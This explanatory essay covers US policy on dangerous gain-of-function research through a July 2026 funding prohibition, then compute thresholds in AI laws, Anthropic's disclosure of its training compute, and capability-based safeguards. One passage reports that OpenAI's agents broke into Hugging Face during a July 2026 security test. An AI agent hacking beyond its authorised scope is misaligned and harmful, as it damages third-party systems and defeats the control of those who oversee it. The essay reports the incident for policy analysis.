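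Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods of the ferret experiments, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work in January 2012 and resumed about a year later, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Their moratorium closely resembled Berg's, but it did not end in an agreement comparable to Asilomar.

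The government first responded in March 2012 by requiring review of experiments that used one of 15 listed agents and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. Officials could then require changes or refuse funding. The same seven effects were used again in 2026, but with a different consequence.

In October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH later said that the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which then received exceptions. Deciding which experiments the pause covered also required judgement. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure, describes emails about an informal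 committee of NIH scientists who advised on which proposals counted. NIH had decided that the pause did not cover hybrid coronaviruses made in Wuhan, China. Some of these viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes, and critics disputed the officials' account.

In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals before funding work expected to make a pathogen that could already cause a pandemic more dangerous. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, called the principles reasonable but thought the review should be stronger. By 2021 the department's panel had considered only three proposals, partly because the funding agency had to recognise a project as dangerous before anyone else would review it.

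The 2017 rules covered pathogens that were both highly contagious and highly lethal. COVID-19 exposed a gap in this definition because it killed only a small proportion of those infected and still caused a global disaster. In 2022 the government's advisers therefore proposed reviewing research on less lethal pathogens too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The pandemic also made the subject bitterly political because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory.

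A new policy in May 2024 covered two categories of research. The first was research that others could misuse. Its list of agents was much longer than before and included every select agent, according to NIH. The second was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for stricter rules since the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus and thought it clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would learn few details about risky projects.

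The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the order left it unclear which policy applied in the meantime. The replacement came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

### The policy of July 2026

The White House dated the new policy 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research with a biological agent falls within this term if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

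1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
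7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly, and trade losses in an important crop. A change that makes a mild plant virus slightly more stable would be on the list of outcomes, but would probably threaten nobody.

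These are almost word for word the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The government changed the consequence from review to refusal of funding and dropped the list of agents. Any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil supplies or damage natural resources now counts. The policy describes this as a move from regulating by list to regulating by risk.

It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017, but leaves the select agent regulations and export controls in force. Two experiments show how much the change of scope matters. In the table, "not covered" means only that the policy in that row doesn't cover the experiment.

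| Policy | Making H5N1 spread between mammals | Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a useful drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Review for possible misuse | Not covered |
| 2014 | New federal money paused | Not covered |
| 2017 | Review by the health department before funding | Not covered |
| 2024 | Review by the institution and the funding agency | Not covered, because the list left tuberculosis out |
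| 2026 | No federal money | No federal money if the result could seriously harm society |

The policy creates a category of "potential" dangerous research, which the government may fund after an independent board has reviewed it. Research falls into this category if experts would expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome with serious consequences. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

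Suppose a university team wants to find out how a virus might escape a new vaccine. Its leader must first state in writing whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the leader and a university committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits before the team applies for funding. If a funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not produce the forbidden result. The plan cannot rely on containing the dangerous version of the experiment, as the rules in 1976 did.

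The board then has about 90 days to advise the agency. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement, and it must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. Agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

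Scientists whose funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report the danger within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institution can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. Compliance is also a condition of payment under federal fraud law, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit.

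The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. Computer-only research remains eligible for funding, even if it designs a new pathogen, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), and a group of federal agencies is to follow how AI and biology develop together.

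Universities that receive federal life-science money must report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others pay for. They do not have to stop it, though the government strongly encourages them to. Organisations without federal money have no duties under the policy, but those that do not supervise such work may find it harder to win federal funding later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new law.

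The policy also bars funding for any life-science research in countries of concern, which include China. Before funding research in other foreign countries, an agency must check that the laboratory's safety rules match American standards.

### Whether this is a ban

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. Legally, the policy bars only funding, so a private company that made H5N1 more transmissible would not violate it, although select agent rules would still apply. By contrast, a British scientist who kept an embryo for 15 days could go to prison regardless of who funded the work.

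For many scientists, the practical difference is small. Research on dangerous viruses requires expensive laboratories, and the US government funds much of it. A university is unlikely to risk all its federal life-science grants for one privately funded experiment, even where the policy requires only a report. The bar has the least effect on companies and wealthy donors who do not need federal money.

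The prohibition also depends on someone's judgement of how dangerous the research is. Under the definitions, a very unlikely outcome needs no review, a non-trivial chance triggers review, and a substantial risk rules out federal funding. The definitions don't put numbers on these probabilities, and the size of the harm needs a similar judgement. In Kaplow's terms, the policy is a standard, although its supporters present it as a clear rule.

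The definition also depends on benefits. The policy's opening states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", because its benefits cannot justify the risks. But a footnote tells officials to weigh the benefits for new medicines against the possible harm. Reviewers could read this as a narrow allowance for vaccine research or as a reason to approve almost any useful experiment. A ban on cloning a person, by contrast, applies regardless of the benefits.

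The policy's effect therefore depends more on where the board draws the line between potential and prohibited research than on the word "prohibition". If the board treats most flu experiments as potential research that scientists can redesign, the new system will resemble the 2017 review with a stricter panel. If it finds a substantial risk in most of them, the policy will effectively ban them for anyone who needs federal money.

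### The government's case and its critics

The government argues mainly that some experiments carry risks no benefit could justify. It also objects to leaving the decision with the agencies that fund the work. Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer assess themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, also claims in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective policies.

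The argument about independence is strong, because the earlier reviews began with the agency that wanted to fund the project and rarely went beyond it. The argument about clarity is weaker, because the old lists were narrow but scientists could check whether a pathogen was on them.

Microbiologists argue that prohibiting research has risks of its own. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from the American Society for Microbiology warning that the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer more spending on safe laboratories and training. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks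 the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research generally. Gronvall also points out that scientists do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

The penalties make that uncertainty risky. Declaring too much delays a scientist's work by some months of review, but declaring too little could lose a university its grants for five years. Some scientists will choose a safer topic instead, and there will be no way to count the studies they never proposed.

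Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he supports stricter control. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. But he told Reardon that officials could apply the 2026 policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Under a vague standard, a lenient board could approve the experiments that worry Lipsitch most, while a nervous university could stop harmless ones.

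The evidence on benefits does not settle the dispute. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew on 11 publications, several official reports and interviews with eight experts. It found that scientists had learned from the disputed research how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found broad agreement that the research could cause serious accidents or be misused, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Eight experts are a small sample, and basic research often helps medicine in ways that are hard to trace. Still, a field with clear risks and disputed benefits is easier to restrict than gene-splicing was after bacteria had begun to make insulin.

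### The 40 suspended projects

NIH began stopping work before the new definitions were issued. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), published that June, put the president's order into effect. NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research conducted in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The notice defined this research as work that made an agent more harmful or more transmissible, a definition the University of Maine quoted for its own scientists.

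In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. It also flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter. At least 22 of the suspended awards involved tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually regard it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and used no pathogens.

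The choice of projects depended heavily on who was judging. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and ordered the staff to submit the full list for a pause, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The leaders wanted to pause every project that might be dangerous, including those the specialists had ruled out. A pause that broad could make sense for a few weeks while somebody checked the projects, but it is harder to justify for tuberculosis research that was still waiting a year later.

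Forty organisations objected in a letter led by ASM (2025), which called some of the suspended research essential to public health. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects paused until the agency had its own rules and the new review system existed, after which each project could go through review. By then NIH had also paused at least a few more projects, 虎嗅网 reported.

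The board was due by 18 October, 90 days after the policy's date, and guidance for universities by 17 November, 120 days after it. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, until mid-January 2027, so an agency that missed the November deadline could cite the later one. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused. By early December, neither the White House nor NIH appears to have announced the guidance or the board's members, although an agency could have issued rules with little publicity. The funding prohibition was official policy by then, but nothing public showed that the system for deciding what it covered was operating.

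### Mirror life, forbidden before it exists

The policy refers to mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can make.

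In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of natural molecules, could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes with molecules that fit natural shapes, so they might not respond properly to reversed ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells but had given up. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try and that funders not support the work.

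The main doubt about this scenario is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who raised the concern replied that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that engineers could give it the ability to use others. Nobody can test the whole argument without building the organism. With recombinant DNA, scientists could put a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and learn from a small, contained experiment. For mirror life, they can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but not whether a complete mirror bacterium would survive in soil.

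As with human cloning, few people would lose anything from an early prohibition on mirror bacteria, because no patient depends on them and no company sells them. A later prohibition could be harder, because laboratories would by then have staff, grants and perhaps products to defend. Other scientists consider a ban premature, and no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网.

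Mirror molecules could make useful long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" supported continuing that research. A prohibition therefore has to separate work on these molecules from the steps towards a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

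The 2026 policy mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes to the first of its seven outcomes. It withholds funding for creating one but does not specify which components would bring a project close enough to need review. A scientist applying for federal money to build a mirror ribosome would have to judge whether the work had a non-trivial chance of leading to a mirror organism, and the board would have to decide whether it agreed.

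## Training compute as a trigger for AI rules

Under the American policy on pathogen research, reviewers must judge how likely an experiment is to produce something dangerous. Laws on advanced AI mostly start with the amount of compute used in training instead. Developers may lawfully train a model with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, depending on the law, but doing so triggers extra duties, even if nobody has found the model dangerous.

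### How to count the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

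Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but about a third of 10²⁶, the usual American threshold. To reach 10²⁶ with the same model, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

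The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many newer models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lead to the wrong conclusion that the EU's presumption applied.

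A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 19 weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, training would take about 48 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this estimate without seeing the model, so regulators could use it to check the developer's own figure.

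The result also depends on which stages of training count. In pre-training, developers train a model on a huge body of text. They then improve it with smaller sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total and rarely more than 14 per cent. The EU's AI Act and California's current law count the later stages too. An extra 14 per cent would take a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training over the American threshold.

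The case for ignoring the later stages of training has weakened since 2024. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Counting only pre-training would leave out about half of that computation and make an already poor proxy less accurate.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to identify the models most likely to have dangerous new abilities before anyone had tested them. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way as developers use more compute, along with more data and parameters, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at practical tasks, including harmful ones such as hacking.

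The link between compute and particular abilities is looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps occur because the tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, a regulator can't tell from training compute what a model can do, and can only use it to guess which models deserve a closer look.

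Regulators can also estimate compute before a model is trained, while test results and user numbers come only afterwards. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article published by Transformer in autumn 2024, objects that this would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly have no such abilities.

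Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small firms and universities below the threshold. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can afford the larger run can probably afford to test the result. If it used less compute to avoid the rule, the same methods would produce a weaker model.

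These arguments support using compute as a first filter and later tests to decide on safeguards, as Heim and Koessler recommend. They would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, but only if developers could drop those that proved unnecessary.

### The first two thresholds

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 put the first training-compute threshold into effect. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. President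 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold and imposes heavier duties. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The duties took effect in August 2025, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

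The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, it may include evidence that the model poses no such risk, which the Commission may accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its abilities or reach are comparable, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. Misclassifications are therefore easier to correct in Europe than under a law that defines its scope by compute alone.

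### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill, SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered versions of those models modified with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training.

The bill went well beyond the reporting that Biden's order required. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the means to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

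OpenAI, Google, Meta and many startup investors opposed SB 1047. The investors feared that it would discourage developers from publishing their models for others to modify. Musk and several prominent AI scientists supported it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom objected to the threshold as well as the duties. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Transformer quotes him asking "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning a model's cost and number of computations. The article argues that a regulator still needs some way to decide which systems to evaluate.

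Governor Newsom then appointed the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow it. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener, presents the new version as a disclosure requirement for the largest companies. Newsom signed the bill that September.

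SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had questioned. It covers foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they have applied it.

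The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's release ban, compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers a more favourable explanation for the lighter duties, that legislators knew too little about AI risks to prescribe the right precautions and so made companies disclose evidence that could inform later laws.

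Both explanations are plausible, and the lighter duties also made a crude threshold easier to accept. SB 1047 would have required audits and a shutdown system for a harmless model above the threshold, whereas SB 53 requires its developer to publish some documents. The revenue test addressed the complaint about startups more directly than a higher compute threshold would have.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its threshold combined 10²⁶ training operations with a training cost of about $100 million. The bill also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes. The bill's text limited this to models that had learned from the outputs of a larger covered model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's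 law, with a $500 million revenue test. From January 2027, large developers in New York must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups it with the other two states' laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three states adopted the release ban that made SB 1047 contentious.

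| Rule | Training compute | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Report training plans, security and test results |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown system, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
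| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a risk framework and model reports, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours |

A rule can use spending instead of compute as its trigger. A Michigan bill that Reason Foundation describes would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Accountants can check spending, but a company could cross that threshold by hiring more staff or paying more for electricity, neither of which makes a model more dangerous.

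### What the number misses

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements in language-model training are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later. A threshold still set at 10²⁶ would then correspond to a model that would have taken 16 times as much compute to train in 2023.

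Supporters of compute thresholds reply that legislators can change the threshold as methods improve. Heim and Koessler point out that legislators would first have to agree whether to raise or lower it. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, since smaller training runs can produce the same dangers. Evidence that current models are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is the falling price of computation, which lets less wealthy developers reach the threshold. In 2024 Transformer predicted that the threshold would rise slowly, so that the law would keep covering only the newest generation of models.

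That expectation depended on each generation needing more compute than the last, and it soon proved unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If a legislature had placed the line between two generations, as Transformer proposed, the newer model could have fallen below it.

Distillation lets a developer save compute more abruptly, by training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's ability without repeating its training. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), list distillation among the developments that could make a compute threshold obsolete. The EU's method deals with part of the problem by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training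 data. New York's 2025 bill explicitly named distilled models. Neither solution works well if a developer has copied another company's model without permission, because that developer has a strong reason to hide where the answers came from.

Developers can also have a model use more computation when somebody runs it. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved its answers by working through problems at length before replying. A training threshold does not count that work, so two models on the same side of the threshold can differ greatly in what they do when given a lot of computation. Transformer suggested counting computation during use as well. But while a developer knows the training total when training ends, computation during use depends on how long customers run the model, and nobody tracks the total for a model that anyone can download.

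Some risks have little to do with compute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fake sexual images and racial bias can also come from small models. Supporters of the threshold accept this and want other laws to deal with those harms, which is reasonable as long as legislators write those laws.

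Another weakness is that developers report the figures themselves. Transformer argued that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to lie to the government about it, given the good chance of being caught. That is persuasive for a training run many times above the threshold, but a company slightly above it could choose a counting method that puts it below without lying outright, especially since developers have no single standard. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes technical checks that could confirm a developer's claims about compute without exposing its secrets, but they would need international acceptance to work globally.

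### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including models "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the posts. The figure covers both pre-training and the later stages of training. On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pre-training loss is a measure of prediction error that some developers propose as another basis for limits.

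AI companies usually keep training compute secret from competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives McCandlish's reasons for disclosing it. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, which distorted their view of both the pace of progress and the effect of regulation. Much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and McCandlish expected that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI systems took over more of the research on algorithms.

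Outsiders had been guessing too high. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates the size of training runs from chip numbers and prices, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he thought several of them were probably below 10²⁶. Anyone who had used his earlier estimate to predict which models California's law would cover would have wrongly included those.

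The disclosure is limited evidence because McCandlish did not say which models were below the line, and if only "most" were, the strongest could be above it. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with about 10²⁶. If so, California's threshold still covered Anthropic's most powerful models in 2026 but might soon miss an equally capable model from a competitor. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

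The effect on a company's legal duties is smaller than the effect on individual models. Under SB 53, training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer. If the company is large enough, it must then publish a risk framework, even if all its other models are below the line, but it must publish reports only for models above it. A company that has never crossed the line has no duties under the law, however capable its models are.

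McCandlish also blamed the threshold for a gap in SB 53 that became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The threshold may not be the only reason. Whatever the compute threshold, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

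OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had already concluded that the compute threshold was too high. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the bill in 2025, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish wanted legislators to consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well, because the size of one training run was not enough.

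Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals. It believes it trains models more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the range the change affects. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic admits it can't see other developers' figures. The lower threshold would also impose duties on smaller companies that had none before.

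### Whether 10²⁵ would reach startups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower value before Anthropic disclosed its figures. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

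The draft's duties were heavier than California's. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Few startups would face a blocked release under that test, but the cost of regular evaluations could matter to a company with little revenue. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

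On 30 November Sacks addressed the threshold again, saying that 10²⁵ FLOP was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading frontier models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's statement four days later undermined that comparison, because the proposed threshold was less than ten times below the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026. Other developers may well train at 10²⁷ FLOP, but frontier models no longer have one typical amount of compute that regulators could use to set a threshold a safe distance below.

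Sacks's concern about startups still holds after the correction. At the rental price assumed earlier, a 10²⁵ run costs about $14 million, which many venture-backed companies can raise, and the price falls as chips improve. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more companies each year. But the efficiency gains that bring startups over the threshold also make their models more capable. If a startup can build a model for $14 million that once cost a large company ten times as much, the model is just as dangerous.

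A revenue test would exempt most startups without raising the compute threshold. McCandlish described 10²⁵ as a threshold for large developers, so Anthropic and Sacks may disagree less about the number than about how firmly, and for how long, a law would exempt small companies. But a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very powerful model before it sells anything, and a test based on last year's revenue would exempt it.

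### Keeping the number up to date

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about two and a half years of progress if efficiency doubles every nine months, or 15 months if AI-assisted research halves the doubling time. This assumes that legislators want to keep covering models of the same ability. If they care only about the most advanced models, they need to track the leading developers instead, and the disclosure suggests that they can't do so reliably from public estimates.

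Early versions of SB 1047 offered a way to update the threshold automatically. They also covered models that performed about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be expected to. This clause would have covered efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold, but it would also have required developers to predict, before training, how their model would compare with a hypothetical one. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but thought it might be necessary in such a fast-moving industry. In Kaplow's terms, the clause would have added a standard to a rule, which would have reduced the certainty that made compute attractive.

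From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions still suit the technology, but only the legislature can change them. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls by about 60 per cent during a year of legislative debate.

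## Capability and training-loss limits on AI

AI companies have written rules for themselves that depend on what a finished model can do rather than on the compute used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on a model's errors in predicting text, which developers can measure partway through training.

### Safeguards that depend on abilities

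A company that adopts a capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as the ability to give serious help with making a weapon, and names the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. The company promises that if tests show that a model has this ability, it will apply those safeguards, or hold the model back until they are ready.

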